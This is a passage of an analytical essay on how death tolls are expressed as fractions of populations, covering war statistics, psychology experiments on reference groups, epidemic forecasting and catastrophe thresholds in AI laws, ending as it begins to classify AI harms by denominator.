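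A researcher could reduce this dilution by reporting each country separately. For the Paraguayan War, this gives losses of about 1.1% for Brazil, 0.7% for Argentina and 44% for Paraguay. But each figure then depends on a single country's population. Estimates of Paraguay's population before the war run from about 300,000 to 1.3 million, so 200,000 deaths could be 15% to 67% of it. The pooled figure hardly changes across that range, because most of the combined population was Brazilian.

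### Soldiers in the numerator, everyone in the denominator

Intensity and prevalence both count only battle deaths but divide by whole populations. The result is a valid fraction, since soldiers are part of the population, but it measures only the share of people who died as soldiers in battle. It understates a citizen's chance of dying in the war, sometimes by a lot. Spagat and van Weezel note that adding famine deaths could raise the Korean War's toll from 910,084 to 5 or 6 million. That would raise the war's intensity about sixfold, to between 0.5% and 0.6%.

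The gap is larger still for the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China. Spagat and colleagues cite a dataset with roughly 100,000 soldiers killed in action, while historians think tens of millions of people died. Spagat and colleagues also point out that disease killed more American soldiers than the enemy did in every US war before the Second World War. Battle deaths therefore miss a larger part of the toll in older wars, so comparing battle deaths over time will understate any decline in war deaths.

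Dividing by the number of soldiers would match the numerator more closely, but the count has to include everyone who served at any point, which is harder to find for most wars. The size of the army at the outbreak is too small because countries recruit during a war. Britain had about 400,000 regular servicemen in 1914 and lost more than 700,000 in the war, so dividing by the 1914 figure would give a fraction well over 100%.

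For wars from 1816 to 2014, Williams found no trend in total deaths but a decline in deaths relative to world population, belligerent population and military personnel. However, all three denominators have problems. His code adds the belligerents' populations and armies once for each recorded clash, so a long war with many clashes gets a denominator several times too large. His world population includes only the states that Correlates of War recognises, which leaves out most colonies. It therefore jumps whenever colonies become independent, which exaggerates the fall in the global rate.

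### Dividing by the length of the war

Researchers also disagree about whether to divide by the number of years a war lasted. Braumoeller thinks that doing so hides how deadly long wars are. The Vietnam War killed more soldiers than the Korean War but fewer per year, because it lasted much longer, and a graph of yearly deaths can make the change from one war to the other look like progress. His critics reply that "intensity" ordinarily means a rate, and by that standard the Korean War was more intense.

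The two world wars had about the same intensity, but the First killed a larger share of the belligerent population per year, about 0.32% compared with 0.21% in the Second. The Paraguayan War ranks first of the four wars in the table on both measures, at 0.5% a year.

The length of a conflict matters much more in comparisons with earlier centuries. Pinker lists at least nine atrocities before 1900 that may have killed a larger share of the world than the Second World War did. One is the Middle Eastern slave trade, which lasted from the seventh century to the nineteenth, so most of its victims were born after it began. Mogensen cites the Human Security Report Project, a research group, which calculated that the Second World War was the deadliest event of the last thousand years by share of world population killed per year. It may have been the deadliest ever, depending on the toll of the An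 Lushan Rebellion in eighth-century China. Pinker puts that toll at 36 million deaths. Mogensen calls this figure implausible because it comes from comparing censuses before and after the revolt, and by the later census the state had lost much of its ability to count people.

### The chart of war deaths in the nuclear age

Since the 1990s, American defence officials and nuclear strategists have used a bar chart of war deaths as a percentage of world population. The bars are tall from 1600, much taller during the world wars, and close to zero after 1945. Supporters of nuclear weapons have presented the chart as evidence that deterrence made war less deadly, and a version appeared in the Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review.

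*Wartime Fatalities in the Nuclear Era* (2022), an article in *Statistics and Public Policy*, re-examined the chart. The researchers call the earliest known version the "G.I. Joe" chart, after a cartoon soldier above the bar for the Second World War. Using the data sources named on the chart, they added up the war deaths for each period and divided by world population at the midpoint. Their results roughly agreed with the chart after 1900 but differed greatly for earlier centuries. They also failed to reproduce the 2018 version, even with the data that the Pentagon's historians said they had used. Their results for the early centuries matched that version fairly well, but its twentieth-century figures were much too low.

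Their other main criticism was that the bars cover a century each up to 1900 and much shorter periods afterwards. If war killed a steady 0.01% of the world's people every year, a bar for a century would show 1% and a bar for fifty years would show 0.5%, so deaths would appear to halve even though the rate had not changed. The long bars also make it look as if war killed 2% of everyone who lived in the seventeenth century, when the denominator is only the population at the century's midpoint.

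The researchers then calculated a separate figure for each year from 1600 to the late 1990s, using two databases and spreading each war's deaths evenly over its length. War deaths after 1945 were a much smaller share of world population than in the first half of the twentieth century. But that share was similar to the share in long stretches before the First World War, and sometimes slightly higher. The low level after 1945 was therefore not unprecedented, as the chart had suggested.

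The article partly acknowledges a weakness in this result. The databases list few wars before 1800 outside Europe, North America and Asia, so they probably understate deaths in the earlier centuries. A fuller record might show a larger decline after 1945, though nobody knows how much larger. The article makes no claim about whether nuclear weapons prevented wars, since we can't tell from death fractions how many people would have died without those weapons.

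## Does the reference group change how serious people judge the same deaths to be?

People usually put more value on saving a given number of lives when those lives are a larger share of the group at risk, which psychologists call the *reference group*. Many experiments show this effect, but a 2021 replication of one of the best-known found the opposite preference. Most of these experiments measure how worthwhile people think it is to save lives, not how bad they judge a number of deaths to be, so they are only indirect evidence about how readers react to a death fraction.

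### The refugee camps

In 1994 more than a million Rwandans fled to neighbouring Zaire, where many caught cholera in crowded camps. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) reports two experiments based on the crisis. In one, 54 undergraduates played officials of a small country and compared pairs of aid programmes of similar cost. One programme would improve roads, one would create jobs, and two would each save 4,500 refugees by providing clean water. The two water programmes differed only in the size of the camp, 11,000 people or 250,000.

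The students compared each camp separately with the roads or jobs programme on a scale from −6 to +6, where a positive score meant the student favoured the refugees. The small camp averaged +0.45 and the large camp −0.20. At the end, nearly all the students agreed that both camp programmes would save the same number of people, yet 44% said it was better to save them in the small camp, 42% had no preference, and 14% preferred the large camp.

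In the other experiment, 162 students considered sending a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated its benefit at 6.46 for a small camp and 4.54 for a large one. They would have sent the plane to a small camp 93% of the time and to a large one 59% of the time. (These results exclude the 17% of students who thought the plane would save many more lives in a small camp.)

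The students marked down the large camps about equally whether the camps already had 5% or 93% of the water they needed. If they had done so for a practical reason, such as worrying that a little water in a huge, desperate camp might start a riot or leave people to catch cholera again, they should have marked down large camps most when those camps had hardly any clean water.

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated both experiments in *Numbing or sensitization?* with 4,799 online participants in the United States and Britain. The table gives *partial eta squared*, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that camp size explains, leaving out the variation explained by the experiment's other factors.

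| Experiment | Original | Repeats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing aid programmes | 0.14, favouring the small camp | 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13, all favouring the large camp |
| Sending the plane | 0.55, favouring the small camp | 0.62 and 0.24, both favouring the small camp |

The plane experiment replicated well. The programme comparison reversed all three times, which is hard to attribute to chance. Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including how participants made the comparison, their politics and whether they put their own country first. Perhaps someone weighing refugees against jobs at home sees a camp of 250,000 as the bigger emergency. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, the paper's entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt and records the outcome as mixed.

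### Two pedestrians in Pittsburgh

The two camps differ in more than their denominators, because far more people go without water in the large one. A closer test would describe the same event with different denominators. *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) came close to this with 121 adults at Pittsburgh's airport. All of them read about a plan for barriers and a footbridge at an intersection where cars killed two pedestrians a year. Some read that the two were among 4 people killed at that intersection, others that they were among 112 killed in southwestern Pennsylvania, and others that they were among 1,700 killed in the whole state.

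People gave the plan a higher priority when the group was smaller. On a ten-point scale, after adjusting for how generously each person rated things in general, the averages were 0.66 for 2 of 4, 0.19 for 2 of 112 and −0.25 for 2 of 1,700. The difference between the smallest and largest groups was 0.91 points, just short of statistical significance at the 0.05 level. The experiment that best isolates the denominator therefore found a fairly small effect, with some doubt about whether it is real.

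An earlier experiment by the same researchers found a clearer effect. It compared a programme that would save all 25 people who died each year at one highway interchange with one that would save 25 of the 50,000 who died on American roads. Among 86 people who rated the programmes separately, 51% gave the interchange a higher rating and 15% gave it a lower one. Another 41 people saw the programmes together and could see that both would save the same number of lives. Again 51% chose the interchange, while 7% chose the national programme. But Jenni and Loewenstein admit that people may have found the interchange programme more believable or better value for money.

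"Explaining the Identifiable Victim Effect" tested four possible reasons why people will spend far more to rescue a known victim, such as a child trapped in a well, than to prevent the same number of anonymous deaths: a vivid description, the certainty of death, the timing of the rescue and the reference group. Only the reference group had a consistent effect. The proposed explanation is that known victims become their own reference group. If 120 people are likely to die in plane crashes this year, they are 120 of the millions who fly, but after a crash that kills all 120 people aboard, the victims are 120 out of 120.

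Li and Chapman (2013), in *A big fish or a small pond?*, found the same kind of preference in three more studies. People preferred a large percentage of a small subset to a small percentage of a large one even when the totals were equal, especially when the percentage was large.

### Giving up lives for a larger share

When two options save the same number of people, choosing the one that saves a larger share of those at risk doesn't reduce the number saved. In *Proportion Dominance*, Bartels (2006) used choices where it does. In one scenario, terrorists release anthrax and there is only enough medicine for one city. The medicine would save 225 of the 300 people at risk in one city, or 230 of the 920 at risk in another.

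When 44 students rated such programmes one at a time, on a scale from 0 to 1, they gave 0.88 to those that saved the larger share and 0.76 to the others. When they saw two programmes together, 48% of their answers still leaned towards saving the larger share, although five more people would die. Five lives is a small difference on a total of 230, and the experiment doesn't show how many students would have accepted a larger one.

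In Mata (2016), *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, 100 psychology students faced choices such as saving all 10 people in a small burning house or some of the 100 people in a big one. When both options saved 10 people, students chose the larger share in 62% of the problems. This fell to 35% when the other option saved 11. Most people therefore seem to use the share to break a tie, and a sizeable minority will accept saving one fewer person for a larger share.

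The students who gave up a life tended to answer faster. They were also more likely to make the opposite mistake in a lottery, drawing from a tray with 9 winning balls in 100 instead of one with 1 in 10 because 9 is more than 1. That suggests they chose hastily rather than applying a principle about proportions.

A third experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues suggests how to reduce the effect. They asked 165 students how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million, and told them only how many people the disease had killed the year before. For 65% of the students, the minimum rose with the disease's death toll. The students then learned how many lives each treatment would save and ranked the three treatments.

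| Disease | Deaths last year | Median minimum, among the 65% | Lives the treatment would save | Share saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 15,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 67% |
| B | 160,000 | 60,000 | 15,000 | 9% |
| C | 290,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 7% |

With the number of lives saved in front of them, more than 60% ranked the treatments by that number and only about 16% by the share. (The paper's percentages for this ranking add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong.)

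### An error, or a sign of collapse?

Most of these researchers think it is a mistake to let the reference group affect how serious deaths seem. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues argue that "a life is a life", so the value of saving people should not depend on how many others remain in danger. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, finds "profound incoherence" in protecting a person who is in danger alone and neglecting the same person in a larger tragedy. Most of Bartels's participants agreed, on reflection, that it is wrong to save a larger share of a group when that means saving fewer lives.

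Another argument is that almost any hazard has several possible reference groups. Jenni and Loewenstein compare a disease that kills everyone in the susceptible 10% of a population with one that everybody is susceptible to and that kills 10% of them. Both diseases kill the same number of people, and Jenni and Loewenstein think it probably makes no sense to treat them differently.

The opposing argument is that a large loss can destroy a community as well as the people who die. *Normative scales*, a web text on how to value lives, mentions a model in which large losses are disproportionately serious because they threaten a community's viability. Smallpox killed most of the Mandan in 1837, but the same number of deaths spread across the United States would not have endangered any people's language, villages or government. Jenni and Loewenstein leave room for this argument. They advise against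 using reference groups in public policy, except perhaps when the group is a geographic area or a sensitive demographic group.

Both arguments can be right, because a community's collapse harms its survivors and descendants, in addition to the harm of the deaths themselves. Counting that harm doesn't require treating a death in a small group as worse than a death in a large one. But fear of collapse can't explain most of the experimental results. In the pedestrian experiment, the reference group was the other people who had died in accidents, and no community's survival depends on whether two pedestrians are 2 of 4 road deaths or 2 of 1,700.

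A regional death fraction is useful evidence of possible collapse if the region is a society whose members depend on one another. It is much less useful for a group defined only to calculate a percentage. Even for a real society it is a rough guide, since losing 20% of the population in two months can do damage that the same loss spread over a century would not.

### Deaths per ton and deaths per miner

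The choice of denominator involves values even when nobody is trying to influence the reader. Slovic (1999), in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, argues that danger is real but that risk is "socially constructed", because assessing it always mixes science with judgment. Fatality risk can be measured as deaths per million people, deaths per factory, deaths per ton of a chemical or years of life lost. Each measure gives weight to different things. Counting years of life lost gives a child's death more weight than an old person's.

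His best-known illustration is American coal mining between 1950 and 1970, when accidental deaths fell a great deal per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner. To see how both can happen, suppose 1,000 miners dig a million tons a year and 2 of them die. New machines then allow 400 miners to dig the same amount, and 1 dies. Deaths per million tons fall from 2 to 1, but deaths per 1,000 miners rise from 2 to 2.5.

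A government that needs a fixed amount of coal has good reason to look at deaths per ton, while someone deciding whether to work in the mine should look at deaths per miner. Both figures are valid, but publishing only one favors one answer to whether mining had become safer.

### Toll, population and period

An author who reports a single percentage also chooses a reference group, for instance by saying that the Black Death killed a third of Europe's people or about 7% of the world's. If the experiments are a guide, the larger percentage will make the deaths seem more serious to many readers, though perhaps not by much. Readers also make their own comparisons. A model described in a British Academy article predicts that a medium-sized disaster will shock people more in a country unused to mass deaths, such as Britain.

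A reader needs at least the death toll, the population and the period. "Influenza killed about a fifth of Western Samoa" gives only a fraction and a place. "Influenza killed 7,200 to 8,400 of Western Samoa's 38,000 people in late 1918" lets a reader work out that this was 19% to 22% of the territory and about 0.0004% of the world. The population should be a number, because "Europe" can mean 75 million people in one book and 100 million in another. Putting the toll beside the percentage should also make it easier to judge the deaths by their number, as it did when students ranked the three treatments. It won't work for everyone, since nearly half the answers in Bartels's side-by-side comparisons still favoured the larger share.

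The period a toll covers affects how large it seems, as well as the arithmetic. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the perceived size of a war grew with its death toll raised to the power of 0.32. With that exponent, a war with nine times as many deaths seems only about twice as large. (The paper gives three times, which would need an exponent of 0.5.) When participants saw the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, so nine times the deaths seemed almost nine times as large. Giving the total and the dates lets readers work out the daily figure.

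## How can a regional death fraction inform a forecast for the whole world?

A regional death fraction can help a forecaster estimate how deadly a hazard would be to the people it reached, but not how many people it would reach. A worldwide forecast of deaths needs both numbers. Three simple ways of applying the Black Death to today's population, which differ only in their assumptions about reach, give estimates from 40 million to about 3 billion deaths.

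### The Black Death in 2026

Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a United Nations projection of 8.30 billion people for July 2026. Muehlhauser put the Black Death's toll at 37.7 million people, or 9.7% of the world, and the traditional estimate for Europe is that one third of the population died. A forecaster could keep the number of deaths, the world fraction or the European fraction fixed. The last column gives the reach that each choice implies if the plague again kills a third of the people it reaches.

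| Number kept fixed | Deaths today | Share of today's world | Implied reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toll of 37.7 million | 38 million | 0.45% | 1.4% |
| World share of 9.7% | 805 million | 9.7% | 29% |
| European share of one third | 2.8 billion | 33% | 100% |

Keeping the toll fixed means assuming the plague would reach about 113 million people, as it did in the fourteenth century, although the world's population is now more than twenty times as large. Keeping the world share fixed means assuming it would stop after reaching 29% of humanity. The Black Death stopped partly because nobody carried it across the Atlantic or the Pacific, and we can no longer safely assume that. Keeping the European share fixed means assuming it would reach everyone and be as deadly everywhere as it was in Europe. The last row rises to 5 billion deaths if Benedictow's 60% replaces one third.

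A forecaster could also apply the fraction to the same region today. Europe has about 745 million people, so losing a third of them would mean about 250 million deaths, or 3% of the world's population. In the 1340s, losing a third of Europe's population meant losing 5.5% of the world's, because Europe held a larger share of the world's people.

The rows show how much the result depends on an assumption that is usually unstated. They are not forecasts of what plague would do now, because antibiotics cure most cases if treated early.

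The transfer also depends on an accurate death toll. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, rescaled the deaths from 72 epidemics to the world population at the time they wrote, which gave 2.7 billion deaths for the Black Death. That is almost exactly a third of today's world population, but it matches the share of Europeans who died only by coincidence, because they held fixed the share of the world population that died. They started from a toll of 137.5 million, the midpoint between 75 million and the doubtful 200 million. Muehlhauser's toll would have given about 740 million.

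### Estimating reach and lethality separately

A better procedure starts from how the hazard spreads. The forecaster lists a few scenarios for how far it could get, gives each one a probability, and estimates what fraction of the people reached would die, using past regional death fractions where they are relevant. In each scenario, the fraction of the world's population reached (r) times the fraction of those people killed (q) is the world death fraction. The probability-weighted average of these products is the expected world death fraction.

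It is tempting to save a step by estimating an average r and an average q and multiplying them. This goes wrong whenever the two vary together. The correct formula is

E[r × q] = E[r] × E[q] + Cov(r, q)

where E means the probability-weighted average. The last term is the *covariance*, the average of (r − E[r]) × (q − E[q]). It is positive if the hazards that spread furthest also tend to kill the largest share of the people they reach, and negative if they tend to kill a smaller share. Multiplying out the brackets and averaging gives E[r × q] − E[r] × E[q], which rearranges to the formula.

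In an invented example, a forecaster considers three scenarios for a new disease.

| Scenario | Probability | Reach (r) | Killed within reach (q) | World fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays in one area | 70% | 1% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Crosses a continent | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Spreads worldwide | 10% | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

Multiplying the average reach (13.7%) by the average fraction killed (25.5%) gives 3.5% of the world, or about 290 million people. The correct expected fraction weights the share of the world killed in each scenario by that scenario's probability: 0.7 × 0.3% + 0.2 × 4% + 0.1 × 4.5% = 1.46%, or about 120 million people. The difference is the covariance between reach and fraction killed, −2.0 percentage points. Most of the error comes from the local outbreak, which raises the average fraction killed to 25.5% although it reaches very few people.

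If the fraction killed is instead 5% in the local outbreak and 30% in the worldwide one, the shortcut gives too low an answer. Multiplying the averages gives 1.4%, while the correct answer is 3.5%. The worldwide scenario accounts for three quarters of the expected deaths despite having only a 10% chance.

A single q meant to be multiplied by average reach should be an average of the scenarios' q values, weighted by both probability and reach. In the first version this gives 1.46% / 13.7%, or 10.7%, well below the simple average of 25.5%. The same rule makes the world fraction a population-weighted average of regional fractions.

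Epidemiologists can estimate a disease's reach by simulating how it spreads. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a study for the Center for Global Development, used such simulations to estimate that respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, or about 0.03% of today's world population. That average combines many years with few deaths and a few years with a great many.

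Cirillo and Taleb distrust averages such as the expected fraction. They argue that people preparing for pandemics should look at the largest plausible event, because small errors in a model's inputs can compound into very different outcomes. The expected fraction also doesn't show how severe the worst scenarios are. In the first version of the example, every scenario kills less than 5% of the world, while in the second there is a 10% chance that 27% die. A forecaster should therefore publish the scenarios along with the average.

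### Choosing the fraction killed

The highest recorded regional death fractions come from isolated peoples and are the hardest to apply elsewhere. Applying the 90% loss in the Americas to the whole world would give 7.5 billion deaths, but that loss took a century, involved many diseases, and came with conquest and forced labour. Until 1492, the peoples of the Americas had also lived apart from a much larger population that had accumulated diseases such as smallpox and measles over thousands of years. No large population is isolated in that way today.

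Everyone could still lack immunity to a new pathogen. Almost everyone lacked immunity to COVID-19, which killed about 0.28% of the world's population in four years, so a lack of immunity is not enough to produce losses like those in the Americas. Western Samoa in 1918, where food and medical help ran short, may better show what else has to go wrong. The same shortages could occur in a connected country if enough people fell ill at once, and outside help would be least likely to arrive if every other country had them too. This is a reason to expect the fraction killed to rise as a pandemic reaches more of the world.

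Historically, epidemics that reached a larger share of humanity seem to have killed a smaller fraction of the people they reached. The collapse in the Americas reached the smallest share and killed the largest fraction, influenza in 1918 did the reverse, and the Black Death fell in between. Part of the pattern may be causal, since people who see a deadly disease coming close ports and avoid one another. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) cites modelling which suggests that without such measures COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries.

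A list of famous catastrophes would show that events with wider reach were less lethal even if reach and lethality were unrelated. Suppose an event is equally likely to reach 10% or 90% of the world's population and, independently, equally likely to kill 10% or 90% of the people it reaches. The four combinations kill 1%, 9%, 9% and 81% of the world. If the 81% event has not yet happened, a list of every event that killed more than 5% will contain only local events that killed nearly everyone they reached and worldwide events that killed few. The 1% events are too small for the list, and an 81% event might leave no one to write it. The record is therefore weak evidence that a hazard that reached everyone would be mild.

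Regional cases are selected in another way too, because the places with the worst losses attract the most attention. Applying Western Samoa's fraction of about 20% to today's world would give 1.7 billion deaths, while the worldwide fraction for the same pandemic, 0.9% to 2.7%, would give 75 to 225 million.

The same difficulty affects estimates for the Plague of Justinian. On the advice of a historian of the plague, Muehlhauser multiplied a 20% death rate by the Byzantine Empire's 28 million people to get 5.6 million deaths. The 20% was an estimate for Constantinople, which, according to Fabiano, historians agree was the hardest-hit place. Muehlhauser's historian put the city's dead at about 80,000, which at a 20% death rate implies a population of about 400,000, or 1.4% of the empire. If the rest of the empire lost 10%, the toll falls to about 2.8 million. Fabiano applied the same 20% to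 Europe, North Africa and the Middle East, but presented the result as an unlikely worst case.

Selection also affects estimates of how far diseases spread. Cirillo and Taleb include only epidemics that killed more than 1,000 people, which leaves out Middle East Respiratory Syndrome, with 858 deaths. This makes sense for a study of extremes, but a forecaster who used such a list to estimate how often a new disease spreads worldwide would miss most of the outbreaks that did not spread far and overestimate the probability.

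### Catastrophe thresholds

Researchers who study global risks often reserve "catastrophe" for events that kill at least a tenth of humanity, or about 830 million people today. The Forecasting Research Institute used that threshold in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and experienced forecasters estimated the chances of disasters by 2100. An event counted as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period.

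An event can meet a world death threshold only if it reaches at least that many people. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the U.S. population at 342.6 million in July 2026, about 4% of the world's. An event confined to a country of that size could kill everyone there and still fall well short of 10% of the world's population. The table shows what fraction of the people reached would have to die to meet the threshold.

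| Reach | Who that could be | Fraction killed needed for 10% of the world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | the United States | impossible |
| 9% | Europe | impossible |
| 18% | India | 56% |
| 50% | half of humanity | 20% |
| 100% | everyone | 10% |

India and China are the only countries with more than a tenth of the world's people. A disaster confined to any other country could not be a "10% catastrophe", even if it killed everyone there. So the chance of a 10% catastrophe is the chance of a harm that both spreads widely and kills a substantial share of people. Estimating the chance that a single society is destroyed requires a separate forecast.

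Whether an event meets the 10% threshold depends on the period as well as the population. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed 9.7% of the world's population in eight years. If those deaths were spread evenly, any five of the years would account for about 6%, well below the threshold. He estimates that the conquests of Genghis Khan killed 9.5% in 21 years, an average of about 2.3% every five years. Nothing since the Industrial Revolution comes near 10%, even without a time limit, so forecasters have no modern example from which to work out how often such events happen. His figure for the First World War and the 1918 influenza together is 4.1%.

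Muehlhauser's own threshold is higher, at 15%. He wanted to know how large a loss might reverse the gains in health and income since the Industrial Revolution. The 4.1% loss did not, so he multiplied it by four and rounded the result from 16.4% to 15% to avoid false precision. He calls the choice "somewhat arbitrary" and adds that a much smaller toll could be enough, depending on how the deaths were distributed. For example, losing 5% of humanity evenly across the world would affect trade, food and science very differently from losing the same share by emptying most of North America.

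Lawmakers have set a different kind of threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of California's law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same two numbers in its final definition, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Earlier versions of both laws set higher casualty thresholds, at more than 100 people in California, according to a state Assembly analysis, and 100 or more in New York, according to the business news site PYMNTS.

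The tournament's threshold of 830 million deaths is more than 16 million times the laws' threshold of 50 people. The laws use their threshold to decide what AI developers must assess and report, and a reporting rule that applied only after 830 million deaths would be useless. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's bill gives them 72 hours.

A fixed count of deaths has no denominator, so it stays the same whatever the size of the population. Fifty people are about half a percent of Tuvalu, a Pacific state of roughly 10,000, and less than a millionth of a percent of the world. The limit applies only to deaths in a "single incident", so sixty deaths in one cyberattack would exceed it, but 6,000 deaths in 6,000 unrelated incidents would not.

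Anyone comparing two published probabilities of "catastrophe" has to check how each forecaster defined the word. A 5% chance of an incident that kills more than 50 people is a very different forecast from a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity dies.

### Regional epidemics in world rankings

Four published datasets of past disasters use a world denominator, but their entries are not directly comparable, so the table converts them to deaths as a share of world population.

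| | Muehlhauser | Fabiano | Cirillo and Taleb | Marani and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Events included | wars, regimes and pandemics of up to three decades | natural disasters with over 1 million deaths | epidemics with over 1,000 deaths | epidemics from 1600 to 1945 |
| Plague of Justinian | 2.7% | 0.6–4.4% | 29% | outside the period |
| Black Death | 9.7% | 10% | 35% | outside the period |
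| Largest Mexican epidemic | absent | absent | 2.2% | outside the period |
| 1918 influenza | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.7% |

Most of the disagreement is about the numerator. For 1918, Muehlhauser guessed 60 million deaths, while Fabiano used a recent estimate of 17.5 million. Some denominators are surprising too. Cirillo and Taleb divide the 1918 toll by a world population of 2.3 billion, which is about right for 1940. Using 1.85 billion instead raises their death fraction from 2.5% to 3.2%.

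Fabiano's range for the Plague of Justinian covers two centuries of outbreaks. Since most of the victims were not yet born in 541, he divided by his estimate of 4.5 billion births worldwide during that period. This respects the matching rule, but the result is not directly comparable with the 10% beside it, which is a share of the people alive at the start. His worst case of 200 million deaths would be 79% of the roughly 250 million people alive in 500.

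He also lists a prehistoric population crash, possibly caused by the Toba volcanic eruption, as killing 40% to 90% of the world's population. The genetic studies he cites estimate that loss for people outside Africa, and they measure effective population size rather than deaths. If a fifth of humanity lived outside Africa at the time, a loss of 40% to 90% there would have been 8% to 18% of the world's population.

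The omission of the Mexican epidemics matters to anyone who uses these rankings to judge how bad history has been. The *cocoliztli* epidemic of 1545–48 fits within Muehlhauser's limit of three decades. Cirillo and Taleb put its deaths at 10 million, or 2.2% of the world's population, which would rank it above the Taiping Rebellion (1.6%) and the First World War (0.8%) on Muehlhauser's list.

Deaths from smaller regional epidemics are a tiny fraction of the world population. The next table uses Cirillo and Taleb's death tolls and the regional populations given earlier, with 20 million for central Mexico.

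| Epidemic | Deaths | Share of the region | Share of the world | Deaths rescaled to 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallpox in Mexico, 1520 | 6.5 million | 33% | 1.4% | 108 million |
| Smallpox in Iceland, 1707–09 | 18,000 | 36% | 0.003% | 228,000 |
| Measles in Fiji, 1875 | 40,000 | 27% | 0.003% | 242,000 |
| "Russian" influenza, 1889–90 | 1 million | worldwide | 0.06% | 4.6 million |

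The influenza of 1889 killed fewer than one person in a thousand worldwide, while the epidemics in Iceland and Fiji killed a quarter or more of the population there. Measured as a share of world population, the influenza was still about twenty times as large as those epidemics. This ranking is correct for the share of humanity killed, but it is backwards as a ranking of how dangerous each disease was to the people exposed to it.

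Rescaling also favours old events. Cirillo and Taleb apply their minimum of 1,000 deaths before they rescale. A Roman epidemic that killed 1,000 people would enter the rescaled column as about 38,000 deaths, because the world's population has grown 38-fold since then, while a modern outbreak can enter with barely more than 1,000. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, they warn that rescaling tends to inflate past conflicts and note that historians are less likely to have recorded small events from the distant past.

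### Forecasting straight from the list

Both epidemic studies fit a statistical distribution to the whole list of past epidemics instead of estimating reach and lethality separately. This has the advantage that the data already reflect the covariance between reach and lethality, because each epidemic had its own combination of the two.

Cirillo and Taleb found that a few enormous epidemics dominate the total so heavily that the average toll appears infinite, although no epidemic can kill more than everyone alive. They therefore stretched the scale near that limit before fitting a curve to the tolls. With a limit of 7.7 billion, a toll of 137.5 million becomes about 139 million, while a toll of 3.85 billion becomes 5.3 billion. After converting back, they estimated an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people. This is higher than the historical average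 of 13.9 million because it allows for epidemics larger than any so far.

The fit held up when they changed every toll at random by up to 20%, and when they dropped up to seven epidemics at a time. But estimates can differ by much more than 20%. Their figure for the Black Death is more than three times Muehlhauser's, and for the Plague of Justinian it is eleven times his.

A deeper problem is using the limit of 7.7 billion for every epidemic on the list. The smallpox that struck Iceland in 1707 could kill at most 50,000 people there, and the plague of the 1340s could not reach the Americas. A worldwide limit is reasonable for a forecast, since a new disease could now spread everywhere, but the tolls that determine the shape of the curve come mostly from times when diseases often could not spread worldwide.

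Marani and colleagues avoid an upper limit by measuring *intensity*, which is deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's length in years. For the 1918 influenza they use 32 million deaths over three years, or 0.57% of the world a year. A disease that killed 1% of humanity in a month would have an intensity of 12% a year, higher than that of a disease that killed 10% in a decade. Intensity suits a study of strain on hospitals, but a forecaster who needs the total fraction killed has to multiply it by the epidemic's duration.

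Their method also counts two outbreaks of the same disease in overlapping years as one epidemic, even if they happened in different regions. Only 182 of their 395 epidemics have a known death toll.

They estimate that an epidemic as intense as that of 1918 should now occur about once in 880 years, or once in about 290 if new diseases emerge three times as often. These calculations let the number of epidemics change over time but keep the distribution of their intensities as it was between 1600 and 1945. A forecaster who thinks that air travel lets an outbreak reach more people than it could then would also have to raise the intensities, which requires a separate estimate of that reach.

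## Which denominator fits AI harms that could spread worldwide, and which fits local ones?

The world denominator fits an AI harm that could reach almost anyone, such as a contagious virus engineered with a model's help. A harm confined to a fleet of cars, a group of chatbot users or a combat zone needs the exposed population as its denominator, because dividing a few deaths by 8.3 billion people gives a number too small to be useful. Some harms need both denominators, since a product can have users everywhere and endanger very few of them. World death fractions for AI are so far only forecasts.

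### Four questions about the mechanism

The way a harm spreads is a better guide to its denominator than the technology behind it. Four questions settle most cases:

- What channel carries the harm to people?
- Would any boundary stop it?
- Does it spread faster than people can respond?
- Is everyone on the channel about equally vulnerable?

How far a harm can spread depends on its channel, its speed and the boundaries around it. A boundary counts only if it would hold during the event. In the 1918 influenza pandemic, the ocean protected American Samoa, where officials quarantined arriving passengers, but not Western Samoa.

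The speed at which a harm spreads matters because people can put up new barriers to its spread if they have time. Suppose 100 people have a disease and the number of infections doubles every three days. About 102,000 people will have caught it if governments take 30 days to respond, and about 105 million if they take 60. A disease that doubles every ten days would have infected only 6,400 people after 60 days, and health officials could plausibly trace them all.

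A single death fraction can be misleading when some of the people reached are much more vulnerable than others. If a harm reaches everyone in the world, kills 2% of a group that makes up 1% of the population, and leaves everyone else unhurt, it kills 0.02% of the people it reaches. But the risk is 2% for people in that group and zero for everyone else.

The table applies the questions to six AI harms.

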